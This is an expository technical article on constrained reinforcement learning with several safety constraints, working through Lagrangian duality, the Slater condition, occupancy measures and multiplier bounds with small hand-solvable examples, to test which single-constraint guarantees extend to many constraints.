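# Constrained reinforcement learning with several safety constraints: which single-constraint guarantees carry over

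## The problem with one constraint and with several

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds requirements that are separate from the reward. For example, a robot may have to finish its task while staying inside a permitted region and not letting its battery run flat. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network controller that maximises throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. The designer sets a limit for each requirement, and training looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while meeting all the limits.

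Most real tasks have several such requirements. Much of the theory covers exactly one, often with a short remark that more constraints would change nothing essential. A few definitions and one example small enough to solve by hand are enough to test that remark.

### The model

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a rule giving the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. A policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total:

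V_r(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ]

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). This upper limit roughly measures how far ahead the agent has to look, and powers of it appear in nearly every bound in the field.

A constrained Markov decision process has m further signals, the utilities u_1, …, u_m, and a threshold b_i for each. Write V_i(π) for the same expected discounted total with u_i in place of r. The problem is then:

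maximise V_r(π) over all policies π, subject to V_i(π) ≥ b_i for i = 1, …, m

Each inequality is a utility constraint, and a policy that satisfies all m of them is feasible. Safety papers often use costs and budgets instead, which are equivalent with the sign reversed. The constraints apply to expectations, so a policy can meet every threshold on average and still have bad individual runs.

Most algorithms for this problem work through the Lagrangian, which folds the constraints into the objective:

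L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ_1 (V_1(π) − b_1) + … + λ_m (V_m(π) − b_m)

The multiplier λ_i is a nonnegative weight on constraint i, and with m constraints the multipliers form a vector λ. Once λ is fixed, the thresholds only subtract a constant, so maximising the Lagrangian over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the combined reward r + λ_1 u_1 + … + λ_m u_m. The largest value it can reach is the dual function:

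D(λ) = the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies π

D(λ) never falls below the best reward a feasible policy can earn, because for a feasible policy every term added to V_r(π) is zero or positive. Every choice of multipliers therefore gives an upper bound, and the next step is to find the multipliers that make it smallest. The difference between that smallest bound and the best feasible reward is the duality gap. The search is more manageable than the original problem because it is convex and has one dimension per constraint, however large the state space (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*).

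The optimality gap and the constraint violations measure how good a policy is. Let π⋆ be the best feasible policy. The optimality gap of a policy π is V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π), and its violation of constraint i is [b_i − V_i(π)]_+, where [x]_+ = max(x, 0). Both measures are needed, because a policy that ignores the constraints can easily earn more reward than π⋆ and so have a negative optimality gap.

### Three actions, two thresholds

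Take a problem with one state and one decision, after which everything stops. The value of a policy is then just the average of the rewards, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. There are three actions:

| Action | Reward | Utility 1 | Utility 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Both thresholds are 0.3. Only B contributes to utility 1 and only C contributes to utility 2, so the constraints require playing B and C at least 30% of the time each.

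With constraint 1 alone, the best policy plays B with the minimum required probability, 0.3, and A with probability 0.7, for a reward of 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. With both constraints, it plays A with probability 0.4, B with 0.3 and C with 0.3, for a reward of 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.61. Adding the second constraint lowers the best reward by 0.24. Always playing A gives a reward of 1, which is 0.39 more than the best policy achieves under both constraints, but it misses both thresholds by the full 0.3.

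Both optimal policies have to randomise. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks one action per state, but, as Lu and colleagues note, a constrained one in general does not.

The dual function is easy to write down here. The combined reward is 1 for A, 0.5 + λ_1 for B and 0.2 + λ_2 for C, so

D(λ) = max(1, 0.5 + λ_1, 0.2 + λ_2) − 0.3 λ_1 − 0.3 λ_2

D is 1 when both multipliers are 0 and 0.9 when both are 1. Its minimum is 1 − 0.15 − 0.24 = 0.61, at λ_1 = 0.5 and λ_2 = 0.8. This equals the best feasible reward, so the duality gap is zero.

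### Fixing levels instead of weights

Instead of setting thresholds, an engineer could choose two weights and train on the reward r + w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2, as many do.

In the three-action problem, this fails for every choice of weights. With w_1 = 0.4 and w_2 = 0.7, action A has the highest combined reward, so the trained policy always plays A and misses both thresholds. If w_1 is raised to 0.6, the policy always plays B, which overshoots the first threshold and contributes nothing towards the second. At exactly w_1 = 0.5 and w_2 = 0.8, the three actions tie, so the optimal mixture of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 maximises the weighted reward, but so does every other policy, including the one that always plays A.

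The problem also arises when the agent makes more than one decision. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two monitored regions and otherwise as much time as possible in the third, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row. A policy that chooses between its two available moves with equal probability solves this task. If the agent is instead trained on a weighted reward with both weights below 1, it returns to the unmonitored region as often as it can, which is half the time. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays permanently in the corresponding monitored region. If both weights are 1, all policies earn the same weighted reward.

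Two years earlier, Paternain and colleagues, a group with largely the same authors, had written that weights and thresholds trace out the same set of best trade-offs. Both this and the later, seemingly opposite conclusion are correct, because the earlier one concerns values and the later one concerns policies. At weights 0.5 and 0.8 the dual function is 0.61, the correct optimum, but that value does not identify a policy that attains it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the optimal constrained policies always lie inside the set of policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. That set can be far larger, and in both examples it contains every policy.

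The weights also do not determine the thresholds. If both thresholds in the three-action problem rise from 0.3 to 0.4, the best policy chooses A with probability 0.2 and B and C with probability 0.4 each, for a reward of 0.48, but the optimal multipliers are still 0.5 and 0.8.

In the constrained formulation, the designer sets both thresholds to 0.3 and the algorithm finds the weights. It raises λ_i while constraint i is below its threshold and lowers λ_i when the constraint is above it. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, warn against confusing this problem with maximizing a fixed weighted reward, because the Lagrangian looks like a weighted reward but its weights have to change during learning.

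The practical case for constraints extends beyond reinforcement learning. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties in deep learning, gives the example of a network that must have at least half its parameters at zero. Finding a penalty weight that achieved this without overshooting took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. A threshold is stated in the units of the quantity it limits, but a weight only has meaning relative to the reward and the other requirements, so several weights have to be chosen jointly. (The policy above that always plays B is what happens when one weight is slightly too high.) *Position* also argues that loosening a threshold visibly changes the specification, while lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. For safety work, this difference in accountability seems at least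 as important as the effort of tuning.

A weighted sum may well be a better model than a constraint when a quantity is a soft preference and no one would defend a specific limit on it.

### What is known for one constraint

The results whose extension is at issue appear together in one paper. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, study an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier according to the violation. They had introduced it in Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020), *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the longer paper by Ding and colleagues in 2025. With m = 1 they rely on the following:

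- The duality gap is zero, provided that some policy exceeds the threshold by a positive margin.
- If a policy π̄ exceeds the threshold by ζ > 0, the optimal multiplier is at most (V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π̄))/ζ.
- After T iterations the average optimality gap and the average constraint violation are both O(1/√T), meaning at most a constant divided by √T, and the constant does not depend on the number of states or actions.

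The first was already standard, and the third is the paper's main theorem for problems with finitely many states and actions. At a rate of 1/√T, halving the error takes four times as many iterations.

In that theorem, Ding and colleagues average b − V_1(π) over all T policies before discarding negative values, so a surplus in one iteration can offset a shortfall in another. Suppose an algorithm facing constraint 1 alone always plays A in seven iterations out of ten and always plays B in the other three. Its average violation is zero, yet seven of the ten policies produce none of utility 1. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this measure soft violation and contrasts it with hard violation, which adds up the shortfalls and ignores surpluses. In the ten iterations above, the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is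 2.1.

### The remark

In Remark 1, Ding and colleagues explain that they use a single constraint for notational convenience, and add that "our convergence guarantees are readily generalizable to the problems with multiple constraints". They do not spell out the generalisation there.

Such remarks are still common. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues likewise treated one constraint for simplicity and wrote that their method "naturally extends" to more. It would be unfair to read much into either remark, since authors use them to keep notation light. Replacing the number λ with a vector is indeed easy, and the definitions above needed only a sum to cover several constraints.

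Other researchers do keep track of the number of constraints. In its survey of earlier work, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats handling multiple constraints as a goal in its own right and lists the 2020 result of Ding and colleagues under the single-constraint setting. Lu and colleagues give the number of constraints its own column when they compare guarantees for the final policy an algorithm produces. Five of the thirteen earlier results in their comparison cover only a single constraint. Two of the thirteen come from a 2022 paper by Ying and colleagues, in which the number of policy updates needed to reach accuracy ε grows roughly as 1/ε² for several constraints but only as the logarithm of 1/ε for one. A difference this large suggests that the number of constraints is more than a matter of notation, though these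 are upper bounds, so the difference may partly reflect what Ying and colleagues could prove.

An extension that somebody did carry out in full is also informative. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021), in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, analyse a related method with m constraints from the start. They had to prove a new version of the multiplier bound, and their bounds on the optimality gap and on the violation both contain a factor of m². Ten constraints therefore make the guarantee a hundred times weaker than one does, at least on paper. (Their rate in the number of iterations is also slower than 1/√T, but for an unrelated reason: the algorithm learns from a single continuing stream of experience and has to estimate its gradients as it goes.)

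When m exceeds 1, "violation" can be defined in more than one way. Lu and colleagues require every constraint to hold to within ε. Zeng and colleagues bound the sum of the violations, which can reach mε if each constraint is violated by up to ε.

The phrase "readily generalizable" thus leaves open which single-constraint results still hold with several constraints, how their requirements grow with m, and what additional assumptions they need about the constraints jointly.

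## Why the duality gap stays zero

The zero duality gap carries over most easily of the known single-constraint results because its proof doesn't depend on m, the number of constraints. The proof does require that the values policies can achieve form a convex set. If the set isn't convex, a gap can occur even with one constraint.

### From action probabilities to visit frequencies

The problem is not convex in the action probabilities. For example, a machine might earn 1 for every step it runs, with a discount factor of 0.5. At each step, the agent either lets it continue or stops it for good. Always continuing is worth 2, and stopping at the first step is worth 1. A policy that continues with probability 0.5 at each step is halfway between these two, but its value is about 1.33 rather than their average of 1.5.

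The standard remedy is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γ^t × Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Every value is linear in them:

V_i(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) × the sum over all (s, a) of u_i(s, a) ρ_π(s, a)

The same holds for V_r, with r in place of u_i.

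Always continuing puts the whole occupancy measure on "running, continue". Stopping at once puts 0.5 on "running, stop" and 0.5 on the stopped state. The average of the two measures has 0.5 on "running, continue", 0.25 on "running, stop" and 0.25 on the stopped state. A policy that continues with probability 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, while the machine runs produces exactly these frequencies. Its value is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, the halfway value that the naive average did not give.

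This works in general. With finitely many states and actions, a set of nonnegative numbers ρ(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one linear equation per state s′:

the sum over a of ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ × the sum over all (s, a) of P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)

Here μ is the distribution of the starting state and P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) takes this characterisation from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. An average of two solutions of linear equations is also a solution, so the set of occupancy measures is convex. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives back the policy.

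### The proof for m constraints

The proof asks how the best reward responds when the thresholds move. For a vector ξ = (ξ_1, …, ξ_m), let the perturbation function be

P(ξ) = the maximum of V_r(π) over policies with V_i(π) ≥ b_i + ξ_i for every i

P(0) is then the optimum of the original problem.

To see that P is concave, let π be optimal for the shifts ξ and π′ for the shifts ξ′, and let t lie between 0 and 1. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, some policy has the occupancy measure tρ_π + (1 − t)ρ_π′. Its values are the corresponding averages of the values of π and π′, so it meets the threshold b_i + tξ_i + (1 − t)ξ′_i for every i and has reward value tP(ξ) + (1 − t)P(ξ′). The best policy for the averaged shifts has at least this reward value. The number of constraints makes no difference, because one occupancy measure fixes every value and so a single averaged policy handles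 all m constraints at once.

A concave function lies below its tangent planes. At ξ = 0 this gives numbers λ_1, …, λ_m with

P(ξ) ≤ P(0) − λ_1 ξ_1 − … − λ_m ξ_m for every ξ

None of these numbers is negative, since lowering a threshold cannot reduce the best reward. They are the multipliers. To see this, take any policy π and set ξ_i = V_i(π) − b_i. The policy meets the shifted thresholds exactly, so V_r(π) ≤ P(ξ). Combined with the tangent inequality, this gives

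V_r(π) + λ_1 (V_1(π) − b_1) + … + λ_m (V_m(π) − b_m) ≤ P(0)

The left side is the Lagrangian L(π, λ), and the inequality holds for every policy, so D(λ) ≤ P(0). The dual function is also never below P(0), so D(λ) = P(0) and the duality gap is zero.

The argument still needs a tangent plane with finite slopes at 0. Such a plane may not exist if 0 is on the edge of the region where P is finite, because a concave function can become infinitely steep there. The usual way to rule this out is to assume the Slater condition, or joint strict feasibility, which requires a single policy that exceeds all m thresholds by a positive amount. The thresholds can then move slightly in any direction without making the problem infeasible, so 0 lies in the interior of the region.

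Paternain and colleagues state the theorem for m constraints, assuming bounded rewards and the Slater condition. They prove concavity as above, then cite a general result that links concavity to a zero gap. The single-constraint version is a special case of this theorem, so the remark that one constraint generalises readily is wrong about the history of this ingredient.

In the three-action problem, the perturbation function has an explicit form. With thresholds 0.3 + ξ_1 and 0.3 + ξ_2, the best policy plays B and C exactly as often as the thresholds require and A otherwise, so

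P(ξ) = 0.61 − 0.5 ξ_1 − 0.8 ξ_2

as long as both thresholds are nonnegative and their sum is at most 1. The slopes are the optimal multipliers, 0.5 and 0.8. Because P is flat in this region, raising both thresholds to 0.4 changed the reward but left the multipliers alone.

The dual function also equals 0.61 at these multipliers, and no other multipliers give a lower value. The maximum of 1, 0.5 + λ_1 and 0.2 + λ_2 is at least as large as any weighted average of the three. With the optimal policy's weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, that average is 0.61 + 0.3 λ_1 + 0.3 λ_2. The dual function subtracts 0.3 λ_1 + 0.3 λ_2 from the maximum, so it is at least 0.61 for any multipliers.

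### The objection about Slater's condition

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Paternain and colleagues doubted that the theorem added anything. The reviewer wrote that Slater's condition is usually applied to convex problems, while the paper describes its constraints as non-convex. In a convex problem, the condition already implies a zero duality gap, which is the theorem's conclusion.

After the assumptions were clarified, the reviewer agreed that a zero duality gap is non-trivial even when the condition holds. The reviewer still found the condition a strong assumption, because a designer can choose thresholds that no policy meets.

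The condition that some policy exceeds every threshold is meaningful whether or not the problem is convex. Convexity matters when we infer a zero duality gap from that condition, and the occupancy measure supplies it, because the problem is linear in the visit frequencies even though it is non-convex in the action probabilities. This answers the first half of the objection. The second half concerns the thresholds themselves, and it becomes more pressing as the number of constraints m grows, because one policy has to exceed them all.

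For finite problems, the zero-gap result was already twenty years old when another reviewer found no other work on constrained reinforcement learning that mentioned the duality gap. Chen, Dong and Wang credit Altman's book with the theorem that lets them swap the order of optimising over policies and over multipliers, with any number of constraints.

### Finite problems need less, infinite ones more

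With finitely many states and actions, maximising reward over occupancy measures is a linear program constrained by the balance equations and m linear inequalities. Linear programs have zero duality gap whenever an optimal solution exists, even if Slater's condition fails. P consists of flat pieces, so it has a tangent plane with finite slopes even at the edge of the feasible region.

Raise both thresholds in the three-action problem to 0.5. Only one policy is now feasible, half B and half C, with a reward of 0.35, and nothing exceeds both thresholds. The dual function is

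D(λ) = max(1, 0.5 + λ_1, 0.2 + λ_2) − 0.5 λ_1 − 0.5 λ_2

The dual function equals 0.35 at λ = (0.5, 0.8), so the gap is still zero. It also equals 0.35 at every point reached by adding the same positive number to both multipliers, such as (1.5, 1.8) and (100.5, 100.8). In a finite problem, then, losing the Slater condition removes the upper bound on the multipliers, which algorithms depend on, but the gap stays zero.

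With a continuum of actions, an optimal multiplier may not even exist. Suppose the agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1 once, with reward √x, utility −x and threshold 0. Only x = 0 is feasible, so the best reward is 0. For multipliers λ ≥ 0.5, the dual function is 1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it.

Infinite state spaces require further conditions, mostly to ensure that the maxima in the proof exist. Paternain and colleagues assume that the sets of states and actions are compact, and use a 1988 theorem of Vivek Borkar to show that the set of occupancy measures is convex and compact. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that an optimal stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, exists under either of two sets of assumptions. One of these requires compact action sets, transition probabilities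 that vary continuously, and reward functions that may jump up at a limit point but never drop there.

Unbounded rewards require further conditions. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (Guo and Song, 2011) allows them if a common function limits how fast the reward and the costs grow and discounting outpaces that growth. For undiscounted totals, *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes* (2019) adds a Slater-type condition for the constrained case to show that stationary policies do as well as policies that use the whole history.

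These technical conditions apply to each reward or cost function separately, so each added constraint requires checking one more function. Only the Slater condition involves all the constraints jointly.

### More constraints, more randomisation

The bound on how much an optimal policy needs to randomise does grow with m. Guo and Song count k − 1 randomisations at each state where the policy gives positive probability to k actions, then sum over all states. Following Altman, they show that a finite problem with m constraints has an optimal stationary policy with at most m randomisations.

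The count comes from the linear program. A corner solution has at most as many positive entries as there are independent equations, counting one for each visited state and one for each of the m constraints. Every visited state has at least one positive entry, because the policy must take some action there, so at most m entries remain for extra actions.

The three-action problem attains the bound. The best policy mixes A and B under constraint 1 alone, which requires one randomisation, and mixes all three actions under both constraints, which requires two.

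*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the same limit for long-run average rewards, assuming that every deterministic policy settles into a single recurring set of states. Randomising in more than m states is therefore never necessary. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) extends the discounted result to countably many states, where some optimal stationary policy uses at most m more actions than a deterministic one.

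A stationary policy that randomises in only a few states may still randomise infinitely often, because it draws a new action each time it visits one of them. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* therefore also constructs optimal policies that change over time, where the number of constraints limits how many times the policy randomises in any single run.

Guo and Song give a second description of the same structure, showing that under their conditions the optimal occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of m + 1 deterministic policies. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (September 2026) tightens this number for long-run averages to at most r + 1, where r is the dimension of the space that the binding constraints span. Constraints that have slack at the optimum therefore do not increase r, and neither do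 constraints that merely repeat others. If the three-action problem also required utilities 1 and 2 to add up to at least 0.6, m would rise to 3 but r would stay at 2, so three deterministic policies would still be enough.

These statements describe what an optimal policy looks like. Even with a zero duality gap, finding such a policy from the optimal multipliers is a separate problem.

### Neural-network policies

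The proof assumes the agent can use any policy. A neural network with parameters θ can represent only some policies, and the average of two of their occupancy measures may belong to a policy outside the class. Paternain and colleagues handle this with an approximation bound. They call a class of policies ε-universal if for every policy π there is a θ such that, in every state, the absolute differences between the action distributions of π and the policy given by θ add up to at most ε.

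Suppose |r| ≤ B_0 and |u_i| ≤ B for every i. Write P⋆ for the best feasible reward over all policies and D_θ⋆ for the smallest value of the dual function when only the network's policies are available. Under the assumptions of the zero-gap theorem, their result is

P⋆ ≥ D_θ⋆ ≥ P⋆ − (B_0 + B‖λ_ε⋆‖_1) ε/(1 − γ)

where λ_ε⋆ is the vector of optimal multipliers after every threshold has gone up by Bε/(1 − γ), and ‖λ_ε⋆‖_1 is the sum of its entries.

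The sum comes from raising each threshold by Bε/(1 − γ). The network policy closest to the best unrestricted policy for the raised thresholds loses at most that much of each utility, so it still meets the original thresholds. Raising threshold i lowers the best unrestricted reward by at most λ_i times the increase, and these reductions add up over the constraints. The approximation error in the reward itself contributes the B_0 term. The best feasible network policy therefore achieves at least the lower bound, so the duality gap within the network's own class is at most P⋆ minus that bound.

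(The constant needs a correction. One line of the published proof omits a factor 1/(1 − γ), so the bound as printed fits values multiplied by 1 − γ. For ordinary discounted totals, both the error term and the amount added to the thresholds should have (1 − γ)² in the denominator. At γ = 0.99 this makes them a hundred times larger.)

The number of constraints, m, affects this bound through the sum of the multipliers. In the three-action problem, with B_0 = B = 1, no discounting and a small ε, the bound is 1.5ε with constraint 1 alone and 2.3ε with both constraints. Ten constraints with multipliers near 1 would give about 11ε, compared with 2ε for one such constraint. The sum need not grow in proportion to m, because constraints with slack have multiplier zero. If the raised thresholds are infeasible, the multipliers are infinite and the bound is vacuous.

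Paternain and colleagues claim in a heading that there is "(almost) no price to pay" for parametrising. The sceptical reviewer still found this too good to be true after their reply, because ε/(1 − γ) is large when γ is close to 1 and ε is the approximation error in the worst state. The reviewer has a point, since Paternain and colleagues concede that most neural policies output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance, which is not enough to approximate every policy. This seems to be a particular problem with constraints, because the optimal policy may have to split its probability among up to m + 1 quite different actions in one state, which a single bell curve cannot do.

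Their experiment illustrates the effect of a coarse policy class, though with a single constraint. An agent has to cross a river by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe, shorter route with 99% probability. When the Lagrangian was maximised exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. Merging neighbouring grid cells into blocks forced the agent to act identically in every cell of a block. The gap grew with block size, and with the largest blocks the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

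### Where the argument breaks

For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is a linear function of the values (V_r, V_1, …, V_m). A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. If the set of achievable values is not convex, the dual function is therefore the same as it would be for the hull, but the best feasible reward may be lower than over the hull. This difference is a duality gap, and it can appear even with one constraint (m = 1).

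Deterministic policies are the simplest case. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) notes, so banning randomisation does not change the dual function. In the three-action problem with constraint 1 alone, the only feasible deterministic policy always plays B and earns 0.5. The smallest dual value is still 0.85, so the gap is 0.35. With both constraints, no deterministic policy is feasible. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states and one constraint in which the only optimal policy is stochastic, except at two particular starting distributions.

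Teams of agents that act independently face the same difficulty. Suppose two agents each choose left or right and earn 1 if they match. They must both choose left at least 16% of the time and both choose right at least 16% of the time. If they can share a coin flip, they can always match and earn 1. If each randomises alone, they do best by each choosing left with probability 0.4, or each choosing right with probability 0.4, and they match only 52% of the time. For any fixed multipliers, some pair of actions is optimal, and independent agents can play that pair, so the smallest dual value is still 1 and the gap is 0.48.

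*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that requiring independent policies adds quadratic equations to the linear ones that define occupancy measures, and that convexity fails as a result. The paper constructs an example with a duality gap of 3/4 and shows that the gap is positive exactly when no optimal joint policy splits into independent ones. In its analysis of a primal-dual method, the bound on constraint violation contains a term equal to twice the gap, which more training does not remove.

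In multi-agent problems, the number of constraints m often grows with the number of agents. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent its own constraint and allows objectives that are nonlinear in the occupancy measure. Finding the global optimum in this setting is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm is guaranteed to converge only to a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no first-order improvement.

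Robust problems, in which the agent must meet its constraints under the worst transition model from a given set, can have a positive duality gap for a different reason. The model that is worst for the reward may differ from the one that is worst for a utility. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen with two states, two actions and one constraint. In its example, the agent earns reward in its home state and utility in the other state, from which it always returns home. At home, it can either stay or take an action that moves it to the other state with a probability known only to lie in a range.

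With a discount factor of 0.5, a leaving probability between 0.25 and 0.75 and a utility threshold of 0.1, their formulas give a best feasible reward of 1.727 and a smallest dual value of 1.755. (The paper's illustration sets the threshold at 1, which no policy in the example can reach.) The gap is small, but it invalidates any proof that assumes the gap is zero. Ma and colleagues point out that a primal-dual algorithm could still converge.

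In the machine example, one stationary policy could replace a coin toss between two policies, but its probability of two thirds depended on how the machine behaved. This dependence causes the gap in the robust problem. There, a single random choice at the start, with a 45% chance of always trying to leave and a 55% chance of always staying, attains a reward of 1.755. No stationary policy can match both the reward and the utility of this mixture, because it would have to try to leave about 37% of the time to match the reward under the reward's worst model and about 42% of the time to match the utility under the other model.

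## One policy must satisfy every constraint with room to spare

With one constraint, a designer can easily check strict feasibility by training an agent on the utility alone and seeing whether its value exceeds the threshold. With m constraints, every utility can pass this check separately even when no policy meets all the thresholds together. The Slater condition requires a single policy that exceeds all of them.

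### The joint margin

The slack of a policy π on constraint i is V_i(π) − b_i. The joint margin is the largest value that a policy's smallest slack can take:

ζ = the maximum over π of the minimum over i of (V_i(π) − b_i)

The Slater condition holds exactly when the margin ζ is positive. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) defines the margin this way when it extends a single-constraint analysis to m constraints.

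In the three-action problem with both thresholds at 0.3, always playing B exceeds the first threshold by 0.7, and always playing C exceeds the second by 0.7. Each constraint alone therefore has a margin of 0.7. But the probabilities of B and C add up to at most 1, so the amounts by which a single policy exceeds the two thresholds add up to at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the smaller amount is at most 0.2. Playing B and C half the time each exceeds both thresholds by 0.2, so the joint margin is 0.2.

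Suppose that for each of the m constraints, some policy exceeds that constraint's threshold by at least ζ_0 and meets all the other thresholds. Averaging the occupancy measures of these m policies gives a single policy with a slack of at least ζ_0/m on every constraint, so the Slater condition holds. If the separate policies violate each other's constraints, as "always B" and "always C" do, their average may be infeasible.

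Adding a constraint can never increase ζ, because it adds a term to the minimum for every policy, but it can reduce ζ a great deal. For example, the three-action problem can be extended to m utilities, each produced by a different action, with every threshold set to 0.05. Each constraint alone has a margin of 0.95. The best joint policy spreads its probability evenly over the m useful actions, so the joint margin is 1/m − 0.05, which is 0.45 for two constraints, 0.05 for ten and 0 for twenty. A guarantee that contains ζ but not m can therefore get much worse as constraints are added.

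### Bounding the multipliers

The margin matters mainly because it limits how large the optimal multipliers can be. Let π̄ be a policy with a slack of at least ζ on every constraint, and let λ⋆ be a vector of optimal multipliers. The dual function at λ⋆ is at least the Lagrangian of π̄:

V_r(π⋆) = D(λ⋆) ≥ V_r(π̄) + the sum over i of λ_i⋆ (V_i(π̄) − b_i) ≥ V_r(π̄) + ζ (λ_1⋆ + … + λ_m⋆)

The equality on the left is the zero duality gap. Rearranging gives

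λ_1⋆ + … + λ_m⋆ ≤ (V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π̄)) / ζ

For m = 1, this is the bound Ding and colleagues use. For larger m, the right side has the same form, but it limits the sum of the multipliers, and ζ is the joint margin.

The last step of the derivation requires one policy with positive slack in all m terms. If we replace π̄ with the policy "always B" in the three-action problem, the first inequality becomes 0.61 ≥ 0.5 + 0.7 λ_1 − 0.3 λ_2. λ_1 can then be arbitrarily large, provided λ_2 is large enough.

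If π̄ is the half-and-half policy, its reward is 0.35 and the bound is 0.26/0.2 = 1.3. The true multipliers, 0.5 and 0.8, also add up to 1.3. The bound is exact because every policy maximises the Lagrangian at these multipliers and π̄ has the same slack on both constraints.

The best feasible reward is not known in advance, so an algorithm usually replaces the numerator with the largest possible difference between two rewards, which is 1 here. This gives a bound of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, for constraint 1 alone and 1/0.2 = 5 for both constraints. The true values are 0.5 and 1.3, so in this example the second constraint also makes the bound looser.

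### Why algorithms need the bound

Primal-dual methods keep their multipliers inside a bounded region to limit the size of each update. If the region is too small, the algorithm solves a different problem from the original one.

Suppose the multipliers can sum to at most B. For a policy that violates some constraint, the Lagrangian is lowest when the multiplier on the largest violation is B and the others are zero. This minimum is the policy's reward minus B times its largest violation. In the three-action problem, always playing A has a reward of 1 and a largest violation of 0.3. With B = 1 its minimum is 0.7, which is higher than the best feasible policy's 0.61. With B = 2 it is 0.4. The two policies are equal at B = 1.3, the sum of the optimal multipliers.

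*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) proves a general version of this for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. An algorithm that solves the capped problem to within an error δ violates each constraint by at most δ divided by the amount by which the cap B exceeds the sum of the optimal multipliers. The paper sets B to 1 more than its upper bound on that sum, so no violation exceeds δ.

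Other papers use regions of other shapes, and the shape determines which measure of the multipliers they bound. Zeng et al. and Buckley et al. cap each multiplier separately, which gives a box, so they need to bound only the largest multiplier. Chen et al. use a ball and bound the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares.

| Source | Quantity bounded | Upper bound | Region for the multipliers |
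|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Tewari | Sum | 1/(ζ(1 − γ)) | Sum at most the bound plus 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Euclidean norm | (Slater policy's cost − a lower bound on the optimal cost) / its smallest slack | Ball with a radius somewhat above the bound |
| Zeng and colleagues | Largest multiplier | 2/(ζ(1 − γ)) | Each multiplier at most the bound |
| Buckley and colleagues | Largest multiplier | 2(1 + ω)/(ζ(1 − γ)) | Each multiplier at most twice the bound |

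The first row gives Hong and Tewari's bound converted to ordinary discounted totals, because they multiply all values by 1 − γ. The last row applies when the returned policy must satisfy every constraint. The ω in that row is the size of a small random perturbation that Buckley and colleagues add to the rewards for technical reasons.

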